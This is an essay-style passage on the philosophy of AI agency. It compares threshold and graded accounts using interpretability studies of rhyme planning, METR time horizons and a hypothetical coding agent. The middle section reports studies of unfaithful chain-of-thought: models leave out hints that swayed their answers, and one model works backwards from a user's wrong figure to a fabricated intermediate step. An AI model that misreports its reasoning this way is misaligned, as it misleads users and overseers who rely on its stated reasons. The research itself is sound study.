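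An observer has more freedom in attributing goals, but experiments can limit it. Any behaviour is consistent with a system valuing every outcome equally, so we can't use that assumption to predict what the system will do next. More specific goals can turn out to be wrong. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the Sokoban network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Someone who took the poor route to be its goal would not have predicted this. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames. If it is, the choice is not arbitrary, and some verdicts about agency are better supported than others.

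## Whether a language model answering a question is acting

A woman types "Which is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" into a chatbot, and the words "The Danube" appear. A neighbour who gave her the same answer would have been acting. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Like the Sokoban network, the model can fit early steps to a later one, though no one programmed it to. It can also produce reasons for its answers in plain English, which no rat or game-playing network does.

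### How a model produces an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe the process in GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose basic design later ones share:

1. The program splits the text into tokens. "Elephants don't play" becomes "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play".
2. It replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers and adds a code for the token's position. Tokens with related meanings have similar lists.
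3. The lists go through 96 blocks of calculation. Each block has an "attention" step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second step that transforms the result.
4. The network computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.
5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end.

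If token i has the score s_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, "Danube" with a score of 6 and "Rhine" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, "Danube" has a probability of about 98%. At a temperature of 2 this falls to about 88%, so the woman would get the wrong river about one time in eight.

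Training has two main stages. Engineers first train the network to predict the next token in passages of text, adjusting its connections to make the actual next token more probable. They then use reinforcement learning, often with people's ratings of its answers as rewards. Butlin's threshold for agency requires reinforcement learning, so a model that has gone through only the first stage would fail it, while one that has gone through both would seem to pass, even if they give the same answer.

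A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It might write that the Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long and the Rhine about 1,230, and then name the Danube. It still produces one token at a time, but the working becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer. This helps because the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A multiplication that is too long for one pass may be manageable if the model writes down partial results and uses them in later passes. Engineers train models to do this by reinforcement learning. In one method, a second model, trained on steps that people marked right or wrong, scores each step. In another, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the better ones receive more reward.

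### A rhyme selected in advance

After training, a model always produces the same probabilities for the same text, which makes its answer look like a reflex triggered by the question. The best evidence against this comparison concerns poetry.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word without much forethought, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers.

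These features could have been active without affecting anything, so the researchers altered them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they instead suppressed the feature for rhyming with "it", the line ended in "jaguar". Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while boosting a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, boosting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. One poem opened with moonlight and normally went on to a peaceful night, but when they boosted "green", it went on to a meadow.

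The words in the middle of the line also depended on the planned ending. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them led to different wording that suited "habit". This dependence is a simple relation of means to end, which a largely fixed response to a stimulus lacks. The spinal frog's wipe, for example, always passes through the same intermediate posture.

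Writing the couplet may also meet Wu's condition for agency, since two endings were available and something selected one of them. But as with the stick insect's reflexes, the question remains what would make the selection the system's own.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some plans. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming to know how common it is.

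Researchers have looked for the same thing in other models. Hanna and Ameisen set a strict standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before that one so that they lead up to it. Being able to read a future word from the network's activity is not enough for either, because a program that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between places in a network where the coming rhyme can be read and places where replacing the network's state makes the model produce another rhyme.

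Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to produce "an" before it produces "accountant", the word that makes "an" correct. The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold corrected many of the failures.

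The same models did much less planning in couplets. When the researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models planned for the rhyme but hardly adjusted the earlier words to lead up to it. They typically retrieved the required sound near the end of the line and picked a word that fit.

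Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no rhyme plan at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, Jacopin replaced everything the network had computed at the line break with what it had computed there for a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it covers, though the signs are weaker in those models. The studies used different methods and may have detected different things, but their results all fit the conclusion that planning is weak or absent in small models and grows with size. If the trend continues, the leading models of late 2026 probably plan further ahead than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

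### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

A reasoning model's written working can look very much like deliberation. The model may list considerations on both sides, find a mistake and change course. But Nadia's list of pros and cons would hardly count as deliberation if she had already made up her mind or left out what actually moved her. Researchers have found counterparts of both problems in language models.

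Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the network, one process had estimated that the sum was near 92 while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. The model had learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, but had learned to add in a different way.

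In another example, a user asked the model to check a calculation, 5 times the cosine of a large number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model could not compute the cosine but wrote that it was about 0.8, a figure it had reached by working backwards from the user's 4. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a reader points out that this is much like rhyming, since in both cases the model fixes the end first and then fills in steps that lead there. This ability to work towards an end fixed in advance distinguishes the model's rhyming from a reflex, but it can also make the model's reasoning unlike deliberation.

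Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often models mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

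Without planted hints, the problem was much rarer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models paired questions separately, like "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful when such answers formed a systematic pattern. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The two studies are compatible because the first covers only cases in which something had already swayed the answer, while the second measures how often one kind of bias appears at all.

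People also leave out things that affect their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen for quality. Nadia may accept the job partly to impress her sister without putting that on her list. An incomplete list can still be part of a real deliberation if what is on it affects the decision.

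It therefore matters whether the written steps affect the answer, and this seems to vary by task. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning on eight sets of questions. The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% on three other sets, where the model could usually have given the same answer immediately.

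In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a model's working is not deliberation, even when it is useful. A model might write several explanations and select the most frequent one, but Keshet says it would not treat them as competing reasons or endorse the winner as its own conclusion. It would still be producing tokens according to learned statistical patterns. This last point is weak by itself, because a description of how neurons fire would not mention reasons either. The rest of the argument depends on what it takes to treat something as a reason. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right that deliberation is a tool for responding to reasons better, the model's working on the algebra problems does at least part of what deliberation is for. But solving more problems correctly is not enough if deliberation requires someone who can ask whether a consideration is a good one and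 who cares about the answer.

### History, repertoire and environment

Most thresholds for agency are older than language models. One exception comes from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, who wanted a condition that people and higher animals meet and that does not exclude machines merely for lacking life or consciousness. They start from Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be up to. On their model, three factors must always influence what an agent does:

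- Its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual.
- Its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of things it can do and can learn to do in new ways.
- Its external environment.

The agent's actions must change these factors in turn, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on many kinds of objects. Bacteria don't qualify, because their reactions depend on what kind of bacteria they are, not on what has happened to each one. This threshold is therefore much higher than the one Barandiaran and colleagues set.

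Language models did not meet this standard in 2024. Their makers prepared them for particular uses and decided what they should learn from conversations. When a chatbot named the Danube, it drew on training that every copy of it shared. The characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 came closest to being an exception. A language model controlled each character and kept a growing record of that character's experiences. The researchers gave one character the goal of holding a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them passed the invitation on, and characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters agents, but only within the simulation.

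They expected their negative verdict to become outdated quickly, and wrote that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out. One feature they found missing, answers that depend on the system's history with the user, has since become common. From 2025, for example, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. If the woman once mentioned a cycling holiday, it may now add that there is a famous cycle path along the Danube.

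It is less clear whose history this is. The same network serves millions of people, with a separate record for each. If the individual is the network together with one person's record, there are millions of individuals, and an engineer could merge two by copying some text. A record can contain a single remark or several years of conversation. If any influence from the past is enough, the condition works like "wet", and a chatbot with a memory meets it to a small degree. The requirement to form new goals is harder to meet by answering questions, since each question largely supplies the goal.

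### The conditions for minimal agency, applied to ChatGPT

Barandiaran helped to formulate the three conditions that a bacterium seems to meet. He and Almendros have since applied them to ChatGPT and concluded that it fails two and partly meets the third.

A language model doesn't meet the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself, and its activity doesn't change the network. The system's boundary is also unclear, as it is for the Sokoban network, because the system could be the network's parameters, the text passing through them or the hardware that runs the network.

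A language model, like the thermostat, fails on normativity because nothing is at stake for it and people set its standards. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured" because it learned from text written by people who had purposes, but they deny that the model has purposes of its own. They also point out that models can often find a mistake in their own output when asked, but don't notice it while writing. Reasoning models have weakened this evidence, since they often stop partway through a solution to correct themselves. The main argument still holds, because the standard they use to correct themselves comes from their training.

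The evidence on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A prompt sets the model going, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe the model as purely reactive, with no internal state. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly sets the conditions for its own later output, especially when it writes out its working. In the rhyming experiments, the network's computation at the line break also affected words several tokens later. This is at least a temporary internal state, although the program could always recompute it from the text.

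A newer model could therefore do better on asymmetry, but greater intelligence would not by itself help it meet the other two conditions. A bacterium meets both, while a model that could prove famous theorems would still fail them if it did nothing to keep itself in existence. On this account, a schoolgirl who adds 36 and 59 is acting, but ChatGPT is only performing an "operation" when it adds the same numbers.

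### Commitment, meaning and chance

Keshet's threshold is for moral responsibility. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone can be morally responsible only if they can make commitments.
2. Making a commitment requires thoughts that have meaning for the person who has them, and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. Therefore language models are not morally responsible for anything.

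Keshet calls the kind of meaning in step 2 intrinsic intentionality and contrasts it with the reading on a thermometer. A reading of "22°C" is about the room's temperature only because people use it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas a man who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet compares a model's output to the thermometer reading.

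Keshet argues that drawing tokens at random varies a model's answers without making the model their author, and O'Brien says much the same of a computer that acts partly by chance. This seems right, though some people see signs of choice when a model answers the same question differently on different occasions. If the draw happens to produce "Rhine", the model has not chosen to mislead anyone. The random draw doesn't count against agency either, because an operator can remove it by always taking the most probable token, and the "rabbit" features would still be active at the line break.

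Keshet supports step 3, the difficult one, partly by claiming that models learn only by predicting text that people wrote, never from their own output. This is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solutions they produce. The reward can depend on whether a solution is correct, not only on whether it resembles human writing. Keshet could answer that a reward from outside still has no meaning for the model. But then the argument no longer depends on how models learn, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against it.

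Even if the conclusion is true, it leaves open whether models act, since a dog can act without being responsible for anything.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in a conversation with a language model, only the human enforces standards of correctness, is accountable and gives the words any practical standing, however capable the model becomes. This is mostly true today, but it partly describes how people treat chatbots, which could change. A chatbot that marks a student's essay already seems to enforce standards on the student, although Fenoglio could reply that the mark counts only if a teacher accepts it.

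Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, nobody has told the woman that the Danube is longer. She could still learn it from the screen, as she might learn the temperature from a thermometer.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

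Interpretationists, who build on Dennett's work, hold that a system really has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole. The system doesn't need to be conscious or to have a particular internal part for each belief. Suppose a chatbot names the Danube however the woman words her question, uses the fact correctly when she plans a trip, and corrects her when she gets it wrong. An interpretationist can say that the chatbot believes the Danube is longer and intends to tell her so.

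On this view, answering her question meets Davidson's threshold because the chatbot answers intentionally. Davidson denied that rats have beliefs because they have no language, and language is what these models are best at. But in an essay on Turing's test, he argued that typed answers alone cannot show what a machine means, because an interpreter also has to see how its words connect with things in the world.

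Under interpretationism, the verdict depends on how consistent the behaviour is. If a model answers yes to both questions about the rivers, we have no reason to credit it with either belief. By this test, there was a much stronger case for crediting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its rate of 0.04%, with beliefs than GPT-4o-mini. The case would be stronger still for more consistent models, so newer systems may change this verdict too, but in favour of agency. A set of beliefs and intentions can also fit a system's behaviour more or less well, so it is natural for interpretationists to allow degrees of agency, or at least a vague threshold.

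One objection is that behaviour is not enough, since a vast lookup table could again give identical answers. The 2024 article *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also considers representations inside the model, and argues that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. The "rabbit" features, which a lookup table would lack, are a good candidate for such a representation because they correspond to a particular word and affect what the model writes.

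### Whether thresholds help or hinder

Given such different verdicts, we could stop looking for a threshold. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that threshold accounts hinder the study of chatbots. These accounts usually use adult human psychology as their standard, so they deny agency to every chatbot, along with some animals and infants. This makes it harder to ask how a particular system affects the people around it. Symons and Abumusab think it would be more useful to ask which kinds of agency a system has, and how much of each.

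Their main example is a self-driving car that has crashed. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, investigators must separate the software's decisions from the driver's, which is difficult if they assume that the driver was the only agent. Symons and Abumusab add that the car may have a high level of agency on a motorway, a lower level in a busy city, and hardly any social agency. For instance, it may not be able to determine how close to a crowded pavement it should drive to let an ambulance pass in Lisbon.

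Investigators need to know what the software did, including when it braked and why, but they can find this out without deciding how much of an agent it was. Comparing motorway and city driving also seems to measure the car's skill rather than its agency.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree in their reply that thresholds based on human psychology are too high, but they want to lower the threshold instead of abandoning it. In their view, having some agent-like qualities differs categorically from being an agent, and the difference affects how we should treat a system. We rely on machines but trust people. If language models were agents like us, we could give them responsibilities without supervising them. If they only have agent-like qualities, we should check their output and keep safeguards in place. We also know better what to expect from something when we recognise it as an agent. For example,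 the owners of a cat that pushes things off tables learn not to leave mugs there.

This argument does not show that agency is the important dividing line. People also move mugs away from a washing machine that shakes the worktop. The cat is an agent by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard, yet people don't trust it with the mugs. Whether we trust someone with a responsibility depends on more specific things, such as whether they understand why something would be wrong and whether they have let us down before.

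The two sides are also closer than they seem. Symons and Abumusab support their claim that chatbots are minimal social agents with the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which set a low threshold. They say a chatbot is a distinguishable party to a conversation and steers it by built-in rules, such as the 23 rules given to Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. Barandiaran and Almendros reach the opposite conclusion because they require a system to maintain itself and to have its own norms. A ventriloquist's dummy is also a distinguishable party to a conversation, but its only norms are the ventriloquist's. Sparrow does more, since it applies its rules to remarks that nobody foresaw, but those rules came from DeepMind.

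The woman who asked about the rivers can decide whether to believe the answer without settling this dispute. She needs to know how often the chatbot gets geography wrong, and she can find that out by checking some of its answers against an atlas.

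## How to classify a language model that carries out a long task

The chatbot that named the Danube wrote one answer and stopped. The same kind of model can also work for hours on a job described in a few lines, changing files and running programs. Most of what it does during such a job is too flexible to be a reflex and too routine to be deliberation.

### What a coding agent does

Suppose Priya maintains a town library's room-booking program. Before going to bed one evening, she asks a coding agent to find out why the program sometimes double-books rooms and to fix the fault without changing any live bookings.

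The agent consists of a language model, some tools, a memory and a loop. The tools are programs that open and edit files, run commands or search the web. The memory is a set of notes that the model can write and reread. The loop is a short program that carries out whatever the model requests, adds the result to the model's text and runs the model again. The night might go like this:

1. The model reads Priya's request, writes a short plan and asks to open some files.
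2. It writes a test in which two people request the same room in the same second. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
3. It edits the code and runs all the tests. The double booking has gone, but the cancellation page no longer works, so it revises its plan.
4. When the text grows too long for the model to process, it saves a summary in its notes and continues from there.
5. It stops when the tests pass, when it runs out of ideas, or when it needs a permission that Priya has not given.

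*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) traces this pattern to a few systems from 2022 and 2023. These include ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with tool use, and Reflexion, which criticised its failed attempts and tried again.

Running the tests after every edit resembles a driver's gear changes. At some points the agent does something more like Nadia's week of deliberation. It might write out the reasons for locking the whole calendar during a booking and for locking only one room, though these written reasons may not determine its choice. Most of its steps are somewhere in between.

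### Why a time horizon does not measure agency

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task such agents can manage. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first time human experts on many tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. A simple curve of the right shape is

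P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 27/4 = 6.75 hours, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. The hours refer to how long the tasks take people, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon does not necessarily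 work for that long.

The horizon compares a system's success with human speed, so although it keeps rising, it does not show how much agency a model has. A system with no agency can do well on this comparison. A pocket calculator, for example, finishes in seconds a page of long divisions that would take a person all afternoon. A cat would fail all of METR's software tasks, but it is still an agent on most accounts that allow animals to be agents.

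The measurement also begins after someone has set the task. Ferreira notes that benchmarks of this kind assume the system should act and, if they consider holding back at all, treat it as a failure. Suppose Priya's agent found that it could not finish without changing the live bookings, and stopped to ask her. It would fail a timed test, even though stopping would show that it was still following her instruction after hours of work. Two agents with the same horizon could differ greatly in how often they stop in such cases.

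In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use task length more cautiously, as a rough indicator of how complex a goal a system can pursue. Even this use requires care, because a long task can have a simple goal. Copying out ten thousand addresses, for example, would take a person days.

### Definitions that give every program the same verdict

A common argument for degrees of agency is that existing definitions do not distinguish between AI systems. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that narrow definitions exclude every AI system and broad ones include them all. Davidson's definition is narrow because it requires beliefs and desires. Longin thinks these must arise within the system itself, whereas engineers supply whatever representations a program has.

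The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues are broad. Longin thinks every AI system meets them, because its hardware or software separates it from its surroundings, it uses computing resources to affect those surroundings, and its programmers gave it a goal. Priya's coding agent and her email filter are therefore classified the same way under either definition.

Longin proposes a scale with the broad definition at one end, the narrow one at the other and further sets of criteria in between. One intermediate step would require a system to track where things are and what others are trying to do with them, but would not require it to represent anyone's beliefs. Young children may do this before they understand what a belief is. The scale has discrete steps, so it amounts to a series of thresholds, like Sebo's three levels.

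Half of this argument depends on a generous reading, since Barandiaran and colleagues hold that spending energy is not enough for agency and that the system must also have a norm of its own. Facal reports that Barandiaran told a 2026 symposium that present AI might be better described as intelligence without agency. On this stricter reading, both definitions exclude the coding agent and the filter. Longin could reply that the definitions still don't distinguish between the two.

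A definition of agency has to distinguish a coding agent from an email filter only if the two differ in agency. No program counts as alive, but engineers do not propose degrees of life in response. They compare programs by speed, accuracy and cost. A gradualist therefore has to show that the coding agent has more agency than the email filter, not just more skill or power.

### Dung's five dimensions

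Dung answers this partly by appealing to usefulness. An account that grades systems in several respects conveys more than one that sorts them into agents and non-agents. Dung leaves open whether this usefulness is evidence about what agency really is, or only a reason to use the word in this way. A threshold theorist could accept the second claim and lose nothing by it. The five dimensions are:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimum, a system seeks certain states in many different circumstances, so that attributing goals to it helps us predict its behaviour. Bacteria qualify, but tables and pocket calculators do not. A high score requires goal-directed control, as in the novice rat.
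- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system can start behaving without a prompt from anyone. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers or its genes built in.
- Efficacy. The system affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its output.
- Planning. The system has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
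- Intentionality. The system acts for reasons. Dung's proposal is that beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, are enough for this.

A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock over a lamp, but Dung would give it no score for autonomy or efficacy. To be autonomous, a system needs a goal that it pursues independently. A system must therefore be at least minimally goal-directed to count as an agent. In Dung's account, agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, but only above this minimum.

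Dung scored chatbots low because they did nothing until someone typed a prompt, produced only text and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Dung allowed that additions such as tools could change this, and such additions now have. Priya's agent edits files and runs commands itself. Dung would still call its efficacy low rather than absent, since Priya supervises the work and can undo it. The agent starts when she asks but then takes hundreds of steps without her, and some other agents start on a schedule or when an error report arrives. Priya's agent also keeps notes, so it can use what it found out in earlier sessions.

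Experimenters could test a coding agent for goal-directed control much as they test rats, by making its goal less valuable. While the agent repairs a library's room-booking page, they could leave a notice among the project files that the library will stop lending rooms next week. An agent that responds to the current value of its goal should report this and ask whether the repair is still worth making. One that reads the notice and keeps working on the page resembles a rat that, after long training, keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

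Intentionality is the hardest score to update. Dung counts explicit verbal reasoning as possible evidence that a system can reflect on its reasons. Coding agents produce a lot of such reasoning, but philosophers still disagree about whether behaviour can show whether a system has this ability or whether only the mechanism behind it can.

Efficacy may not belong on the list, because it seems to measure an agent's power over the world more than its agency. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency. But the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had this condition when he dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. He depended on a helper to write down every letter, yet he composed the book as fully as any other author would.

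The same doubt applies to the coding agent. Priya could raise its efficacy by giving it the password to the live bookings, and lower it again by changing the password, without changing the model. Dung could reply that the agent is the whole system, including its passwords, but a man does not become more of an agent when someone gives him the keys to a van, and this counts against that reply.

### Ranking a chatbot, a coding agent and a cat

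Dung gives no numbers, so the scores in the table are invented to illustrate how systems compare on this account. A score of 0 means absent, 1 means some and 2 means a lot.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

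Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent therefore has more agency than the chatbot. The rule cannot rank the coding agent against the cat, because the cat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning and intentionality. It cannot rank the cat against the chatbot either, because the chatbot has one point for intentionality and the cat has none. Anyone who thinks a cat is clearly more of an agent than a chatbot must score the chatbot zero for intentionality or reject the rule.

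Adding up the scores would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on arbitrary choices. The coding agent and the cat tie at 7. The agent leads 9 to 8 if planning counts double, and the cat leads 9 to 8 if efficacy does. Scoring "a lot" as 3 instead of 2 also breaks the tie, giving the cat 10 and the agent 9. Dung's rule gives the same verdicts with either number because it uses only the order of the scores on each dimension.

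The rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked, especially when the list of dimensions is long. If scores on different dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems scored higher on all k dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 16 for five dimensions and 1 in 128 for eight. In practice the scores are related, since a system that plans well will often do well in other respects, so the rule should rank more pairs than this.

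### What belongs on the list

Other gradualists use different lists. Chai and Railton name seven capacities:

1. representing the surroundings, oneself and the available options
2. having goals
3. estimating the value of each option
4. deciding
5. planning and monitoring oneself
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and starts itself when dust builds up has several of these capacities to a small degree. A program that only recognises objects in photographs is not usually considered an agent, because it takes no other action.

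The seven capacities overlap, so adding them up would count some abilities more than once. Estimating an option's value combines representation with goals, and autonomy means exercising the other six capacities independently. Chai and Railton avoid double counting by not calculating a total.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, they note that people still set the final goals of most AI systems, much as a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination. The system chooses only the steps. Priya's agent decided to write a test for simultaneous bookings, but it did not choose to work on the library's bookings in the first place. Humans and other animals can also change their final goals. A gradualist can therefore say that coding agents have less agency than cats in this respect, even if the coding agents plan much further ahead.

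Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses eight dimensions, which include embodiment and having parts that work together, but not efficacy. Crook applies them to a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The program scores high on goal-directedness and very low on embodiment. People tend to recognise agents by their bodies and self-initiated movement, so they may not be wary of a program that has neither but pursues its goal well. A single total score would hide this mismatch, which is a good reason to use profiles. But the warning would be just as useful if the program were not an agent.

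Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions chosen for governance. On their account, an entity is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot affect an environment. Their efficacy grade depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts. Complete control of a simulated world gets a 3, and so does limited control of physical objects, because physical damage may be impossible to undo.

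| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks three of the six pairs when applied to these scores. It places Claude with tools above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car above AlphaGo. It cannot rank the car against either language model, because the car can only drive and so scores lower on generality. Without the generality dimension, the rule ranks five of the six pairs and puts the car at the top.

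It is doubtful that generality is part of agency, since a chess grandmaster who can't cook or drive is no less of an agent than a competent all-rounder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a good reason to include it in their list, because a general system can cause trouble in many parts of the economy at once. The list covers what regulators need to know about a system, but a property can belong on it without being part of agency.

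### Five required elements and degrees above them

Ferreira's paper, from September 2026, proposes a mixed view designed for AI systems. To be an agent at all, a system must have five elements, each at least in part:

- Standing intent: commitments that last and guide its choices.
- Situated perception: information about its circumstances as they change.
- Significance appraisal: weighing how much the present situation matters, using something beyond the current input.
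- Constrained selection: choosing among the behaviours it is permitted.
- Feedback and revision: adjusting later behaviour in light of results.

Above this minimum, agency varies in degree. Ferreira scores these five elements and four further features as absent (0), partial (½) or full (1), and averages the scores. Three of the four further features concern whether, when and how to act, including deliberately holding back. The fourth is leaving a record of what the system did.

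| System | Significance appraisal | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Absent | 22% | Not an agent |
| Chatbot without lasting memory | Absent | 33% | Not an agent |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | Partial | 39% | Agent |
| Coding agent | Partial | 56% | Agent |

A system's average score does not determine whether it is an agent. A system with full marks for everything except feedback would average 8/9, or 89%, and would not be an agent. A system with half marks for the five elements and nothing for the rest would average 2.5/9, or 28%, and would be one. Similarly, a moped with a weak engine will take you further than a luxury car with no engine. But this comparison works only if agency needs each of the five elements as much as a car needs an engine.

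Ferreira requires these elements because together they organise behaviour over time. The most questionable is significance appraisal, the only element that separates the chatbot from the chat assistant. Both can refuse a request or ask a question before answering. According to Ferreira, the assistant also draws on what it remembers from earlier conversations and weighs the consequences of using its tools. The current conversation does not count, because it is part of the input.

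This distinction is hard to maintain for a language model. Suppose Priya told the assistant last week that her father was ill, and today it lists a message from his hospital first. The stored remark normally affects the model by becoming part of the text it processes. If she had mentioned the illness ten minutes ago to a chatbot without lasting memory, its network could have received exactly the same text and produced the same list, yet Ferreira would call only the assistant an agent.

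Ferreira can answer that agency belongs to a pattern of behaviour over time, not to a single reply, and that only the assistant kept the remark for later. This is reasonable, but it gives a week's storage more importance than it seems to have. In a day-long conversation with the chatbot, a remark from the morning could still affect its answers in the evening.

The test of consequences is no easier to apply. Ferreira holds that a chatbot refuses without predicting what its reply would cause outside the conversation. But before declining to explain how to open a particular lock, a reasoning model may write that a burglar could use the answer. This arguably counts, at least in part, as weighing a consequence.

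Ferreira recognises that one borderline score can decide the verdict, and advises people to report both verdicts in such cases. A vague boundary would not make the minimum arbitrary. An agent plausibly must respond to more than the latest stimulus, and the five elements are one way to spell this out. But the place where Ferreira draws the line between input and memory seems arbitrary. The coding agent is a clearer case, since it keeps track of its task for hours and changes its approach when a test fails.

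### Why laws draw lines

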